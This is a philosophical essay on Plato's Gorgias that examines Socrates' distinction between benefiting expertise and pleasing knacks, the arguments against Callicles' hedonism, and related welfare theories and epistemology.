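# Expertise that benefits people and knacks that only please them: Socrates' distinction and its tests

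## Plato's Gorgias and the argument that rhetoric is flattery

Plato's *Gorgias* is a dialogue of about 380 BC on the worth of rhetoric, the skill of persuading audiences by speeches. Its main character, Socrates, distinguishes two ways of serving people. A doctor gives patients what will make them healthy, whether or not they like it, and can explain why it works, while a cook gives people what they enjoy. Socrates calls the doctor's practice an expertise and the cook's a knack. He classes rhetoric, perhaps the most admired skill in Athens, with cookery as a form of flattery. The argument fills only a page or two, but it applies to any trade that depends on the approval of the people it serves. In each case, we can ask whether pleasing people does them any good and whether the person who pleases them knows if it does.

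### The speakers and their city

Plato wrote dialogues in which he does not take part. His character Socrates shares the name and much of the life of a real Athenian who was born in 469 BC and condemned to death by a jury in 399. The character's opinions are not necessarily those of the historical Socrates or of Plato, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Rhetoric and Poetry* (2003). The conversation in Plato's *Gorgias* has no fixed date. In the notes to his translation, James Nichols points to contradictory clues about when it is set, which is unusual for Plato.

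Socrates and his friend Chaerephon arrive just after Gorgias has finished a display speech. Socrates does not much mind missing it, because he would rather ask Gorgias what his art is.

Gorgias came from Leontini, a Greek city in Sicily. He was about fourteen years older than Socrates and one of the most famous teachers of rhetoric of his time. In the dialogue, he promises to answer any question and says that nobody has asked him a new one for years. With him is Polus, a younger teacher of rhetoric and also a foreigner in Athens, who studied under Gorgias and wrote a treatise. Socrates puns on Polus's name, which means "colt". Gorgias is staying with Callicles, an Athenian near the start of a political career. No record of Callicles survives outside the dialogue, so many scholars suspect that Plato invented him.

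Gorgias, Polus and Callicles argue with Socrates in turn, and the tone worsens each time. Gorgias is polite, and contradicts himself over whether a trained orator could ever act unjustly. His student Polus angrily interrupts to defend him. After Polus has also contradicted himself, Callicles takes over and defends a life of power and unlimited appetite. Socrates makes the argument about flattery early in the second conversation, when he tells Polus what he himself thinks rhetoric is, a question Gorgias could not settle.

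Gorgias taught rhetoric for money. Athenians decided lawsuits and public policy by vote, in bodies too large for ordinary discussion. Five hundred jurors heard the case against Socrates. Anyone who could sway such a crowd had power over property, war and other people's lives. Gorgias describes his art as the ability to persuade jurors in court, councillors in the council and citizens in the Assembly. He says that whoever has this ability will make the doctor and the trainer his slaves, and that the businessman will turn out to be making money for him.

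Gorgias offers evidence of rhetoric's power. Athens got its harbours and walls on the advice of Themistocles and Pericles, who were politicians, not builders. Gorgias has also persuaded patients to take medicine or submit to surgery when his brother Herodicus, a doctor, or one of Herodicus's colleagues could not. He adds that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for the post of public physician, the orator would win.

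Socrates answers this boast with a distinction Gorgias has already accepted, between persuasion that gives the hearers knowledge and persuasion that gives them only belief. Gorgias has also agreed that orators before a large crowd produce only belief, since nobody could teach so many people such weighty matters in so short a time. So when the orator beats the doctor, a man without medical knowledge is convincing others who also lack it. Socrates concludes that the orator needs only a device for seeming to know more than those who do know. Gorgias cheerfully treats this as an advantage, since one can match every professional after learning a single art. Polus then loses patience and demands to hear what art Socrates thinks rhetoric is, and Socrates replies that it is not an art at all.

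### Four Greek words

The reply depends on words that have no neat English equivalents, and translators part company over most of them.

*Technē* is the kind of knowledge that a shoemaker, a doctor or a geometer has. Nichols's notes to Plato list several of its senses, including art, skill, craft, knowledge, and any ordered and teachable body of knowledge. Both Nichols and W. R. M. Lamb, in his 1925 translation of the *Gorgias*, translate it as "art". "Expertise" is closer, since "art" can mislead a modern reader into thinking of the fine arts in particular.

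*Empeiria* means experience, and in this argument it refers to an ability acquired by experience alone. Nichols translates it as "experience", Lamb as "habitude", and some later translators as "knack". At 463b Socrates pairs it with *tribē*, which suggests repeated practice. Nichols translates the pair as "experience and routine", and Lamb as "habitude or knack". (References such as 463b follow the pages of a sixteenth-century edition and are the same in every modern one.) The English "knack" slightly suggests natural talent. Socrates does grant the flatterer a natural cleverness with people, but in his fuller description of a knack, at 501a, a cook relies on memory of what usually happens.

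Socrates' choice of the word "experience" is somewhat malicious. Polus had grandly declared earlier that people discovered the arts through experience, and that experience makes life proceed by art while inexperience leaves it to chance. Socrates takes over the word, but in his view the orator's experience has never become an expertise, whatever Polus claims in his treatise.

*Logos* can mean speech in general, a formal speech, an argument, a rational account or reasoning itself. Gorgias has said that rhetoric is about *logoi*, speeches, and Socrates now objects that rhetoric has no *logos*, meaning that it cannot give an account of itself. English translations lose this wordplay and can also obscure the meaning. In Lamb's translation, Socrates refuses to call anything "irrational" an art, which makes the orator sound mad. Nichols's "a business that lacks a reasoned account" better conveys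 the complaint that practitioners cannot explain what they do. Socrates then offers to supply a *logos* for his own claim if Polus disagrees, so he holds himself to the standard that he says the orators fail.

Translators mostly render *kolakeia* as "flattery", but the English word is too narrow. It suggests insincere compliments, which a cook does not pay. Socrates defines *kolakeia* at 501c as serving the pleasure of a body, a soul or anything else without regard for better and worse. "Pandering" covers much of this meaning.

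### Four kinds of care and their counterfeits

Socrates tells Polus that rhetoric is a "semblance" of a branch of politics, or a "phantom" of one in Nichols's translation. Even Gorgias admits that he cannot follow this, so Socrates explains the idea from the beginning.

Body and soul can each be in good condition, or only seem to be. Many people look healthy, for instance, and only a doctor or trainer would recognise that they are not. Two practices look after the body, gymnastics and medicine. Socrates calls the care of the soul politics and divides it in the same way, so that legislation corresponds to gymnastics, and justice, meaning the work of the courts, corresponds to medicine. He does not explain the pairing, but presumably gymnastics and legislation build up a good condition, while medicine and justice repair a damaged one. He does later urge wrongdoers to submit to punishment as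 a patient submits to cutting and burning. Sharples (1994), in *Plato on Democracy and Expertise*, lists this comparison among the dialogue's many uses of the doctor.

All four kinds of care seek the best state of what they treat. Socrates then describes flattery almost as a con artist who notices the four, splits into four parts, and passes each part off as one of these kinds of care.

| What it concerns | Expertise | Counterfeit |
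|---|---|---|
| Body | Gymnastics | Cosmetics |
| Body | Medicine | Cookery |
| Soul | Legislation | Sophistry |
| Soul | Justice | Rhetoric |

Cookery could rival medicine because, as Sharples points out, diet was an important part of Greek medical treatment. A cook and a doctor could therefore give competing answers about what to eat. The cook in Socrates' account serves pleasant food and also pretends to know which foods are best for the body. Cosmetics covers paint, polish and dress, which lend people a borrowed beauty and lead them to neglect the beauty they could have had from exercise. This neglect is the only specific harm Socrates names in the scheme.

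Sophistry and rhetoric, the two counterfeits of care for the soul, are much harder to tell apart. Sophists were professional teachers, many travelling from city to city, who offered to educate the young for public life. Socrates concedes that sophists and orators get mixed up with each other, and that neither they nor anyone else knows what to make of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the distinction unclear both in Plato and in the historical record. This matters little to the argument, since Socrates means his criticism to cover both.

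He sums the scheme up "like a geometer", in two proportions:

- cosmetics is to gymnastics as sophistry is to legislation;
- cookery is to medicine as rhetoric is to justice.

Socrates uses the proportions to carry an easy judgement about the body over to the soul, where most Athenians would have resisted it. Hardly anyone would confuse cookery with medicine, and he explains that this is because the soul oversees the body and tells the two apart. If the body had to judge for itself, by its own gratification, medicine, health and cookery would be indistinguishable. He thinks children judge in much that way, and that a doctor who had to compete with a cook before them would starve.

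Socrates says he does not know whether the rhetoric he calls flattery is the rhetoric Gorgias practises, because their conversation never made clear what Gorgias takes his art to be. Summaries often omit this reservation. Socrates criticises only "what I call rhetoric", perhaps out of politeness to a famous guest, but the phrase also leaves open whether every orator fits his description.

### The argument step by step

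The scheme shows where Socrates places rhetoric. His reasons are in a few lines at 465a and in a restatement for Callicles at 500a–501c. He never sets them out as a list, but together they come to something like this:

1. The pleasant is different from the good.
2. An expertise can give an account. Its possessor can explain the nature of what it treats and of the means it uses, and can state the cause of the result.
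3. Rhetoric and cookery aim at the pleasant and ignore the best.
4. Rhetoric and cookery have no account to give.
5. So, by 2 and 4, they are knacks and not expertises.
6. Serving pleasure without regard for better or worse is flattery.
7. So, by 1, 3 and 6, they are forms of flattery.

Socrates assumes the first premise, that the pleasant and the good are different, without argument when he talks to Polus. Callicles later denies it, and Socrates has to argue him out of the denial before the two treat the point as agreed (500d). The argument needs this premise because, if the pleasant and the good were the same, an orator who reliably pleased his hearers would thereby benefit them, and nobody could complain that he had overlooked their welfare.

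Socrates states the second premise most fully at 501a. He says that a doctor has investigated the nature of the patient and the cause of the treatment, and can give an account of each, while a cook has studied neither the nature of pleasure nor its cause. The earlier version, at 465a, is less clear because scholars dispute the Greek text, which *A Textual Note to Plato, Gorgias 465a4* (2015) discusses. In Lamb's translation, practitioners must give an account only of the things they apply, such as foods or speeches. In Nichols's, they must also give an account of whatever they apply those things to. The difference matters because a person might know a great deal about ingredients and nothing about digestion. Whichever reading of 465a is right, 501a requires the doctor to understand the patient.

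The third and fourth premises go more or less untested in the dialogue. Socrates offers to defend his claims if Polus disputes them, but Polus turns instead to the power that orators have in their cities. Callicles agrees when Socrates asks him, but says frankly that he is doing so to finish the argument and gratify Gorgias. Plato can hardly have missed the irony of Callicles conceding a point about gratification in order to gratify someone.

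### Two charges on two grounds

Steps 5 and 7 are separate conclusions that share no premises. At 465a Socrates gives a different reason for each, one about the practitioner's aim and the other about the practitioner's understanding. The practice is shameful, in Lamb's translation, "because it aims at the pleasant and ignores the best". It is not an expertise "since it has no account to give" of what the things it uses really are.

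At 465a Socrates says both that flattery is shameful and that it is not an art, because he is answering two questions from Polus. Polus had asked what art rhetoric is and then, before he had a proper answer, whether it was not a fine thing to be able to gratify people. Socrates scolded him for the order, since one should find out what a thing is before asking whether it is fine or shameful. When Socrates calls flattery shameful, he adds "for here I address you" to Polus, who had raised that question.

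The two charges are slightly less separate in the Greek than in Lamb's English. Where Lamb writes "aims at", the Greek has *stochazetai*, which can mean either aiming at a target or guessing at an answer, and Nichols writes that flattery "guesses at the pleasant". *Two Kinds Of Knowledge In Plato's Gorgias* (2013), a blog post, records an argument in which the philosophers Jason Stanley and Michael Morris favoured "guesses", but it treats either translation as acceptable. The context gives "guesses" some support, because a few lines earlier Socrates uses the same verb to say that flattery found its four disguises by guessing and without knowledge. On that reading, the first charge already contains a hint of the second. But Socrates calls the practice shameful because it leaves out the best, and the phrase that says so means the same in both translations.

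The charges of aiming only at pleasure and of lacking an account need to be kept apart because a practice can be open to one without the other. A confectioner might master the chemistry of sugar and the physiology of taste, and be able to explain exactly why people cannot stop eating her sweets, yet give no thought to what the sweets do to them. She has an account, but she still aims only at pleasure. A village healer might want only to see the sick recover, and give them a bark that has always brought fevers down, with no idea why it works. It would be unfair to call him a flatterer, but by the second premise he has only a knack. Socrates' examples hide these mixed cases because his doctor passes both tests and his cook fails both.

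Sharples raises the obvious objection that even if cooks care nothing for health, giving people what they think they want may take a great deal of skill and understanding. He believes Plato disagreed, and he looks for the reason in the *Republic* rather than the *Gorgias*. But the objection addresses only the second charge. Proving that orators understand their audiences would show that rhetoric can be an expertise, but not that it does the audience any good. A defender who instead pointed to honest orators who care about their city's welfare would still have to explain how their speeches work.

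## Whether what pleases and what benefits can come apart

The charge of flattery depends on the pleasant and the good being different, which Socrates assumed when he talked to Polus. Callicles denies this and defends an extreme version of hedonism, the belief that pleasure is the good. If he is right, a cook who cannot explain his success may still have only a knack, but he is not a flatterer.

To make the charge of flattery matter, Socrates needs actual cases in which something pleases people and does them no good. He does not need to show that pleasure is bad, or that it usually conflicts with benefit. But it is not enough to show that the pleasant and the good are different things, because two different things could still always occur together. If everything people enjoyed did them good, a cook who thought only of pleasure would benefit everyone he fed.

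### The leaking jars

Callicles comes to hedonism through his claim that superior people ought to have more than others. When Socrates presses him to say more of what, he answers that a man should let his desires grow as strong as possible and use his courage and intelligence to satisfy each of them. Most people, he says, cannot do this, so they praise moderation to hide their weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus* suggests that he cares less for pleasure itself than for the intensity and extravagance of pursuing it, and that he takes up hedonism to be rid of temperance.

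Socrates begins with two pictures. The first comes from a fable he attributes to some clever Sicilian or Italian, in which the part of the soul that has desires is a jar, and in thoughtless people the jar leaks. In the afterlife, these people carry water to a leaking jar in a sieve. The sieve is the soul itself, which can hold nothing because it is forgetful and lacks belief. Socrates admits that this borders on the absurd. In the second picture, two men own jars for wine, honey, milk and other things, all scarce and hard to get. One man's jars are sound, so once he has filled them he can stop worrying. The other man's jars leak, and he must keep filling them day and night or suffer extreme distress.

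Taken as an argument, the pictures come to something like this:

1. A desire is a painful lack, and pleasure comes from filling it.
2. A person whose appetites have no limit can never fill them, and suffers whenever he stops trying.
3. It is better to be full and at rest than to be always filling.
4. So the moderate life is happier than the one Callicles recommends.

Callicles immediately rejects the third premise. He says that a man who has had his fill lives like a stone, and that a pleasant life consists in having as much as possible flow in. He is right on his own terms, because if pleasure comes from filling, a full jar yields none, and someone who values only pleasure has no reason to envy its owner. Socrates can only reply that a large inflow requires large holes. He compares Callicles' happy man to a plover, a bird that, according to ancient commentators, excreted while it ate.

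The leaking jars raise a fair doubt about Callicles' claim that large appetites produce the most pleasure, because they also bring large pains and a great deal of work. But a hedonist can accept the doubt and remain a hedonist by concluding that moderate appetites produce more pleasure in the end. O'Reilly (2019) points out in *Planning for Pleasure* that Plato's Socrates often tells hedonists both that they want the wrong life and that they will fail to get the pleasure they want. O'Reilly also takes the forgetful sieve more seriously than Socrates seems to. On her reading, an unrelenting supply of bodily pleasure corrupts the soul and weakens its ability to think. Socrates offers only a fable in support of this, but if it is true, it would be a real case of pleasure without benefit, and the victim would be badly placed to notice it.

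Socrates then asks whether a man with an itch could live happily by scratching all his life, and Callicles says yes. Socrates moves on to the life of a catamite, a youth who makes himself constantly available for a man's sexual pleasure. Callicles, who had earlier blamed Polus's defeat on shame, tells Socrates that he ought to be ashamed of himself. This embarrassment is poor evidence that the catamite's life is bad, because it may reflect only Athenian opinions about sex. The scratcher is the better example because scratching scandalises nobody, yet most people would not wish such a life on a friend, however much he enjoyed it.

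### The thirsty drinker

Socrates' next argument, at 495e–497d, is more formal:

1. Faring well and faring badly are opposites. Like health and disease in the same eye, they cannot be present together, and nobody loses both at once.
2. Thirst is painful.
3. Drinking while thirsty is pleasant.
4. So someone who drinks while thirsty feels pleasure and pain together.
5. The pleasure of drinking stops at the same moment as the thirst.
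6. So pleasure and pain can be present together and stop together, while faring well and faring badly cannot.
7. So pleasure is not the same as faring well, nor pain the same as faring badly.

The conclusion follows, because if pleasure and faring well were the same thing, whatever was true of one would be true of the other. Callicles complains that the questions are petty and continues only because Gorgias asks him to, but he never finds a premise to deny.

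A single pleasure that accompanies pain is enough to show that pleasure and good differ, so it does not help Callicles that many pleasures, such as the smell of a flower, follow no painful lack. The first premise is more doubtful. Seregin, in *Two Arguments against Hedonism in Plato's Gorgias*, points out that Socrates infers that good and bad exclude each other from a general rule that opposites do, and that he counts pleasure and pain as opposites. That rule would make it impossible for the drinker to feel both at once. If the drinker can feel both, some opposites can coexist, and perhaps good and bad can too. Socrates' examples here are health, strength and speed, so he might restrict the rule to conditions of that sort. He would then have to explain why faring well belongs with them and pleasure does not.

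Socrates also blurs the difference between faring well on the whole and faring well in some respect. Nobody can fare both well and badly on the whole, but a person can have good eyes and a bad knee. A careful hedonist draws the same distinction for pleasure. The drinker feels both pleasure and pain, and he fares well on the whole if the pleasure outweighs the pain. Pain cannot also outweigh pleasure, so faring well on the whole excludes faring badly on the whole, as the first premise requires. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, thought of well-being as a balance of pleasure over pain, and some scholars believe that Callicles could have answered Socrates by doing the same.

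*The Sound of Silence*, a paper on this argument, defends it as complete and cogent, and claims that it rules out Bentham's way of avoiding it. This claim has some merit when applied to Callicles. He wants appetites to be as large as possible, so he has to welcome the pain of wanting as a condition of the pleasure. Once he starts subtracting that pain, he has to ask whether smaller appetites would leave a better balance, which leads him towards the temperance he despises. Bentham, however, could ask that question without difficulty.

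Even if Socrates' argument that pleasure and the good are different were flawless, it would not prove enough for his purposes. The two could differ and still always occur together, as thunder and lightning do, so an orator might benefit his audience every time he pleased them.

### Cowards and fools

The last argument, at 497d–499b, exploits Callicles' admiration for brave and intelligent men. When an enemy army retreats, Socrates asks, who enjoys it more, the brave or the cowards? Callicles thinks that they enjoy it about equally, then allows that the cowards perhaps enjoy it more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs what follows roughly like this:

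1. The good is simply pleasure.
2. What makes people good is that good things are present in them.
3. Brave and intelligent people are good, while cowards and fools are bad.
4. Cowards and fools sometimes enjoy themselves at least as much as brave and intelligent people do.
5. So the bad are sometimes no less good than the good.

The conclusion is absurd, so one of the premises must be false. According to the encyclopedia, the second and fourth are hard to deny, so Callicles cannot keep both his hedonism and his view of virtue. But the second premise deserves more suspicion than that. Socrates supports it by comparing goodness to beauty, since beautiful people are beautiful because beauty is present in them. But good things can be present in a person's character or merely in his circumstances. A coward who inherits a fortune has good things without being a good man. A hedonist can likewise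 grant that the relieved coward is well off for the moment but deny that he is admirable.

Callicles might also reply that courage and intelligence are good as means, because they bring more pleasure in the long run. According to the encyclopedia, this is doubtful, since cowards may have had a better chance of survival in a world as full of wars as the Greek one. The encyclopedia also argues that the reply doesn't fit Callicles, who admires the men he considers superior without calculating what their virtues will gain them. So the argument works against Callicles, because he values something besides pleasure, but it would not work against a hedonist who admired no one in this way.

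### What Callicles concedes

Callicles suggests that he has been making concessions in jest, rather than defending his position, and says that of course he, like everybody else, thinks some pleasures are better than others. Socrates complains that Callicles is treating him like a child, but the admission helps Socrates more than his own arguments had. The two quickly agree that the good pleasures are the beneficial ones. They also agree that bodily pleasures are good if they produce health or strength and bad if they have the opposite effects, and that people should choose what is pleasant for the sake of what is good. This gives Socrates the cases he needed, in which pleasures do harm.

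Socrates next asks whether anyone can tell good pleasures from bad ones, or whether it takes an expert in each case. Callicles says that it takes an expert, and Socrates returns to cookery and medicine (500a–b). The step makes sense because they have just agreed that a pleasure is good because of its effects, and nobody can judge those by how the pleasure feels. A diner may be an excellent judge of a sauce without knowing how it will affect his liver.

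Still, Callicles agrees too readily that it takes an expert to tell which pleasures are harmful. People can often tell without one. Most drinkers, for example, learn about hangovers from experience. Expertise matters most where the effects are slow or hidden, so that people draw the wrong lesson from ordinary experience. The need for it also depends on who is enjoying the pleasure. Socrates remarks a little later that doctors generally let healthy people eat and drink as much as they like, but almost never let the sick do so (505a). For a healthy person, pleasure and benefit may coincide most of the time, and a cook who thinks only of pleasure may do no harm.

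Socrates and Callicles also have not settled what makes health good. If it is good only because healthy people enjoy themselves more, then a harmful pleasure is just one that prevents more pleasure than it gives, and a sensible hedonist can accept everything Callicles has conceded.

### Measuring pleasure over a lifetime

Plato worked out this position in another dialogue, the *Protagoras* (trans. Lamb, 1924). There Socrates and the sophist Protagoras discuss the common excuse that people knew what was best but did something else because pleasure overcame them. Socrates says that people who make this excuse think of knowledge as a kind of slave that any passion can drag about.

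Socrates begins by asking what makes a harmful pleasure bad. Overindulgence in food, drink or sex is pleasant at the time, but people call it bad because it leads to disease and poverty, which are painful and prevent other pleasures. They call physical training, military service and surgery good, although these hurt, because they lead to health, wealth and the safety of cities, which bring pleasure or relieve pain. Socrates challenges the public to name any other standard, and he and Protagoras agree that nobody could. On this account pleasure is the good, as long as later pleasures and pains are counted along with immediate ones.

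If "good" and "pleasant" are two names for the same thing, the excuse that pleasure overcame a man means that he did something bad, knowing it to be bad, because the good overcame him. Socrates finds this ridiculous. He says the man must have accepted a larger evil in exchange for a smaller good, and he explains the mistake by comparing it to eyesight. Pleasures and pains, like objects, look larger when they are near and smaller when they are far away. Suppose that a night's drinking gives five units of pleasure and causes eight units of pain the next day. If distance halves the apparent size of the pain, the drinker weighs five units against four and drinks, although he will end up three units worse off. An art of measurement would correct the illusion, and Socrates says in Plato's *Protagoras* (356d–357b) that our salvation in life would depend on it. He concludes that what people call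 being overcome by pleasure is ignorance.

A hedonist can also insist on expertise, and can still distinguish the cook, who serves the pleasure of the moment, from the doctor, who serves total pleasure over time. Surgery hurts for an hour and may allow years of enjoyment. Socrates can therefore make much the same complaint about a cook who never thinks about the total without refuting hedonism. He has to reject only the crude version, on which whatever feels good now is good. O'Reilly's reading of the measuring passage fits this contrast. She attributes the distortion to the effect of time on people's judgement, not to the nature of pleasure, so a better attitude to one's future self would help to correct it.

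On the measuring theory, the only thing wrong with gratification is the pain it brings later. A flatterer whose victims die happy before that pain arrives has done them good. The Socrates of the *Gorgias* cannot accept this. He holds that doing wrong is worse than suffering it, and that a soul needs justice and temperance as a body needs health, whatever the person enjoys. His expert also has greater authority than a measurer of pleasures would. The measurer predicts how much people will enjoy or suffer, and they remain the final judges of whether they did, so anyone could check his work by asking them at the end. Asking would not settle whether Socrates' expert had succeeded, because his patients might be delighted to the last and still be worse off.

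Nobody has the measuring art, and Socrates puts off saying what kind of art it is. It would need a single scale on which every pleasure could be weighed against every other. *Plato's Gorgias*, a University of Vermont summary of the philosopher George Rudebusch's work, calls the assumption that there is such a scale "pleasure monism".

Scholars disagree about whether Socrates himself believes the hedonism in the *Protagoras*. Wilburn (2016) attributes it to the general public and to Protagoras, whom he thinks Plato wants to undermine. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, J. Clerk Shaw's *Plato's Anti-hedonism and the Protagoras* argues that the theory concerns only bodily pleasure and cannot be reconciled with the *Gorgias*. A draft paper, *The Bogus Hedonism of Plato's Protagoras*, argues that the theory fails and suspects that Plato knew it. Rudebusch, by contrast,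 thinks Socrates is consistent across both dialogues. He takes pleasure to be a way of engaging in an activity, not a sensation, and identifies pleasant activity with virtuous activity. If he is right, the pleasure that is the good is not the kind that cooks supply, so what a cook offers still differs from what benefits people, even though pleasure is the good.

### Higher pleasures

John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, also tried to distinguish better from worse pleasures without giving up hedonism. Bentham had valued a pleasure by its duration and intensity, and Thomas Carlyle called the result a "philosophy of swine". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* offers a choice between eighty years of a fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, which feels very faint pleasure for as long as one likes. If only quantity counts, a long enough oyster life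 is the better choice. Some people accept this, but many would refuse the oyster life at any length. Mill answered that pleasures also differ in quality, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare is worth more than any amount of basic animal pleasure. As evidence, he cited the choice of competent judges who had experienced both.

Callicles' concession could mean something similar, that some pleasures are better as pleasures, whatever their effect on health. An entertainer who offered only the lower kind would then leave his audience worse off than it might have been, even if no harm followed. A long-standing objection is that Mill has stopped being a hedonist. He says that nobility adds to a pleasure's value, and if it does, something besides pleasantness seems to matter. Socrates would also be uneasy about Mill's judges, because they qualify through experience (*empeiria*) of both kinds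 of pleasure and need not be able to explain why Shakespeare is better.

### Three theories of welfare and a kind lie

Philosophers commonly follow Derek Parfit in dividing theories of welfare into three kinds. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes his definitions in order to challenge the division. On a hedonist theory, what is best for someone is whatever would make his life happiest, and hedonists understand happiness as the balance of pleasure over pain. On a desire theory, it is whatever would best fulfil his desires throughout his life. On an objective-list theory, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Knowledge and friendship are typical candidates for the good things on the list.

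Suppose a retired man has started writing poetry and shows some to his daughter. The poems are bad, but she tells him they are wonderful, and he is delighted.

A hedonist counts the man's delight as a good, but also considers what happens later. Perhaps he sends his poems to a magazine and strangers laugh at them, or perhaps honest criticism would have helped him write better and enjoy it more. In either case the lie may have deprived him of more pleasure than it gave. If he dies still believing his daughter, and would have gained nothing from the truth, the hedonist would say she benefited him. Robert Nozick's experience machine tests this reasoning with an extreme case. The machine gives people whatever experiences they most value, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of their lives, and they never learn that none of it is real. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in. If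 he was right, pleasing someone perfectly for a lifetime can still harm him.

Hedonists reply that people get more pleasure from reading or playing games if they believe these activities are worthwhile in themselves, so hedonism can explain why the machine repels us without admitting that anything but pleasure is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that philosophers have been too quick to dismiss hedonism because of this one example.

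On a desire theory, whether the lie benefits the poet depends on what he wants. If he wants to write good poems, the lie makes him believe he has done so but brings him no closer to doing it. If he wanted a kind word from his daughter, he got one. On this theory, then, something can please a person without benefiting him when he seems to get what he wants but doesn't.

It is hard to say which desires should count, and whether flattery benefits people depends heavily on the answer. If a life goes better the more desires it satisfies, people benefit from acquiring more desires that they can satisfy. Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning. An addict who went without it would suffer severely. The addict satisfies a powerful desire every day, but it is hard to see what he has gained. Like the man in Socrates' image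 who must keep refilling a leaking jar, he must keep satisfying a desire that returns, and he does not even enjoy doing so. On this version of the theory, a trader who created cravings in order to satisfy them would benefit the public.

Desire theorists therefore tend to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or to ask what a person would want if he knew all the relevant facts. The second test is hard to apply to a comforting falsehood, because learning the facts removes the comfort. Even so, a fully informed poet might prefer that his uninformed self never find out.

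An objective-list theorist who puts knowledge on the list will say that the lie deprived the poet of something good, even if he never discovers it and would not care. But pleasure is probably on her list too, so she has to weigh the pleasure he gained against the knowledge he missed, and she need not condemn the daughter. Some philosophers prefer a hybrid theory, on which knowledge benefits a person only if he also enjoys it or wants it. On this view, if the truth would only have made the poet miserable and he had no wish to know it, he lost nothing by not hearing it.

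Socrates can therefore separate pleasing from benefiting without his own severe view of the soul. Even a hedonist can object to the daughter's lie if it leads to enough misery later. The theories disagree most sharply about a lie that is never found out, and Socrates needs a stronger theory than hedonism to condemn it.

### Whether people are the best judges of their own good

Callicles agrees that it takes an expert to tell good pleasures from bad. An obvious objection is that people know their own tastes, circumstances and hopes better than any expert does, and that someone who claims to know what is really good for them may use the claim to push them around. Economists have a further reason to trust people's choices. Pleasure and pain are private and hard to measure, so welfare economists came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, which people reveal by choosing. On that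 view, a full restaurant is good evidence that the cook benefits his customers, and Socrates' complaint begins to look like snobbery.

A patient is the best judge of whether a treatment hurts, and Socrates can accept that. But people can know their own wants better than anyone else and still choose badly, even by their own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan who has trained as a monk since childhood. He can stay in the monastery or work outside it as a cook or a gardener, and he stays because he has no conception of the other lives. His choice shows what he prefers, but it is weak evidence about which life would suit him best. Aristotle adds a more general reason for doubt, which is that we desire things because we think they are good, and we can be mistaken about that.

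The objection applies most strongly to objective-list theories, because they imply that something can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy it. Some defenders answer that a theory can be both élitist and true. Others put autonomy on the list, which makes running one's own life part of living well. On this view, an expert who takes over someone's choices does that person some harm even if the expert chooses wisely.

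A better reply is that knowing what is good for a person gives nobody the right to impose it on him. A doctor can be right about a patient's diet and still let him eat what he likes. Similarly, one can believe both that most people waste their lives on worthless pleasures and that no one may stop them, which on some interpretations is close to Mill's position.

The anti-paternalist objection is therefore weaker against Socrates' distinction than against the use he makes of it. He tells Callicles that one must restrain the desires of a soul in bad condition, and that individuals and cities must accept correction when they need it if they are to be happy (505b, 507d). Callicles says that he has no idea what Socrates is talking about and tells him to ask somebody else.

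## Giving an account: expertise compared with experience

Callicles agreed that it takes an expert to tell good pleasures from harmful ones, but he did not ask how an expert differs from someone with long practice. For Socrates, the difference is that an expert can give an account of the work. This account condition is plausible but open to question, because many people do a job well and explain it badly, and one school of ancient doctors claimed that medicine did not need the explanations Socrates wanted.

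### What an expert has to explain

At 501a, Plato has Socrates demand an account of both the patient and the treatment. The cook has neither, though Socrates does not accuse him of failing to please. He may please every guest for forty years, but because he cannot say why one dish pleases and another doesn't, by Socrates' standard he has no expertise even in giving pleasure.

Shaw (2011), in *Socrates and the True Political Craft*, separates out a further requirement, knowledge of the good state of whatever the expert treats. Socrates does not list it at 501a, but he needs it. A doctor might understand the heart, and know exactly how a drug lowers blood pressure, without knowing which pressure is healthy. She could predict what the drug would do but not whether to prescribe it. The full condition therefore requires an expert to know and be able to explain:

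- the object, such as the body or the soul;
- the object's good state, such as health;
- the procedures that produce this state, and why they do.

Shaw separates these kinds of knowledge for convenience and allows that Socrates may have thought of them as aspects of a single understanding. But a person can have some of this knowledge and lack the rest, and Socrates seems to be an example. Late in the dialogue he claims to be one of the few Athenians who attempt the true political craft, the care of souls. He has views about what a soul is, and he thinks its good state is a kind of order, which Shaw takes to mean that a person's beliefs, fears and desires do not conflict. Yet he denies knowing these things, and says only that nobody he has met can contradict them without looking ridiculous (509a).

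Socrates' method of refuting people in conversation is also unreliable. Callicles tells him that he seems to be right but says he is not really persuaded, and several of Socrates' companions, including Alcibiades and Critias, turned out vicious. Shaw concludes that Socrates attempts the craft without possessing it. If so, failing the account condition cannot be shameful in itself, since Socrates fails it and hardly anyone could call him a flatterer.

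### What an explanation adds to being right

In Plato's *Meno* (trans. Lamb, 1924), Socrates tells Meno, a young visitor to Athens, that a man with a correct opinion about the road to the city of Larisa is just as good a guide as a man who knows it, since both would bring a traveller there safely. Meno then wonders why anyone values knowledge more highly than correct opinion.

Socrates answers with the legend that the sculptor Daedalus made statues that ran away unless their owners tied them down. True opinions are similar. They do only good while they stay, but soon escape from the mind unless a person ties them down by "causal reasoning", or "an account of the reason why" in the translation that Haslanger uses in *Text Analysis Presentation*. Once tied down, they become knowledge and remain.

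On this view, an explanation makes a belief harder to lose, though no truer or more useful today. A traveller who merely believes that the left fork leads to Larisa has no answer to a confident stranger who recommends the right fork, and he is stuck if a flood closes the road.

But the example of the road does not fit the *Gorgias* very well. People can be sure of a route from having travelled it, without any theory of roads. The man who has only an opinion about the road to Larisa has never been there, so he seems to lack experience, which Socrates belittles when he talks to Polus.

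*Aitia*, the Greek word behind "causal" in Lamb's translation, adds to the difficulty. *Plato's Epistemology* (2020) points out that a cause is only one kind of *aitia*, and doubts that reasoning about an *aitia* is the same as justification. Its author knows that the rumbling outside his office comes from a jackhammer, and his belief is justified because he saw a worker using one that morning. The village healer whose bark has always brought fevers down also has good grounds to expect that it will again. If good grounds are enough to tie a belief down, the healer has knowledge, even though he cannot give the cause that the *Gorgias* demands.

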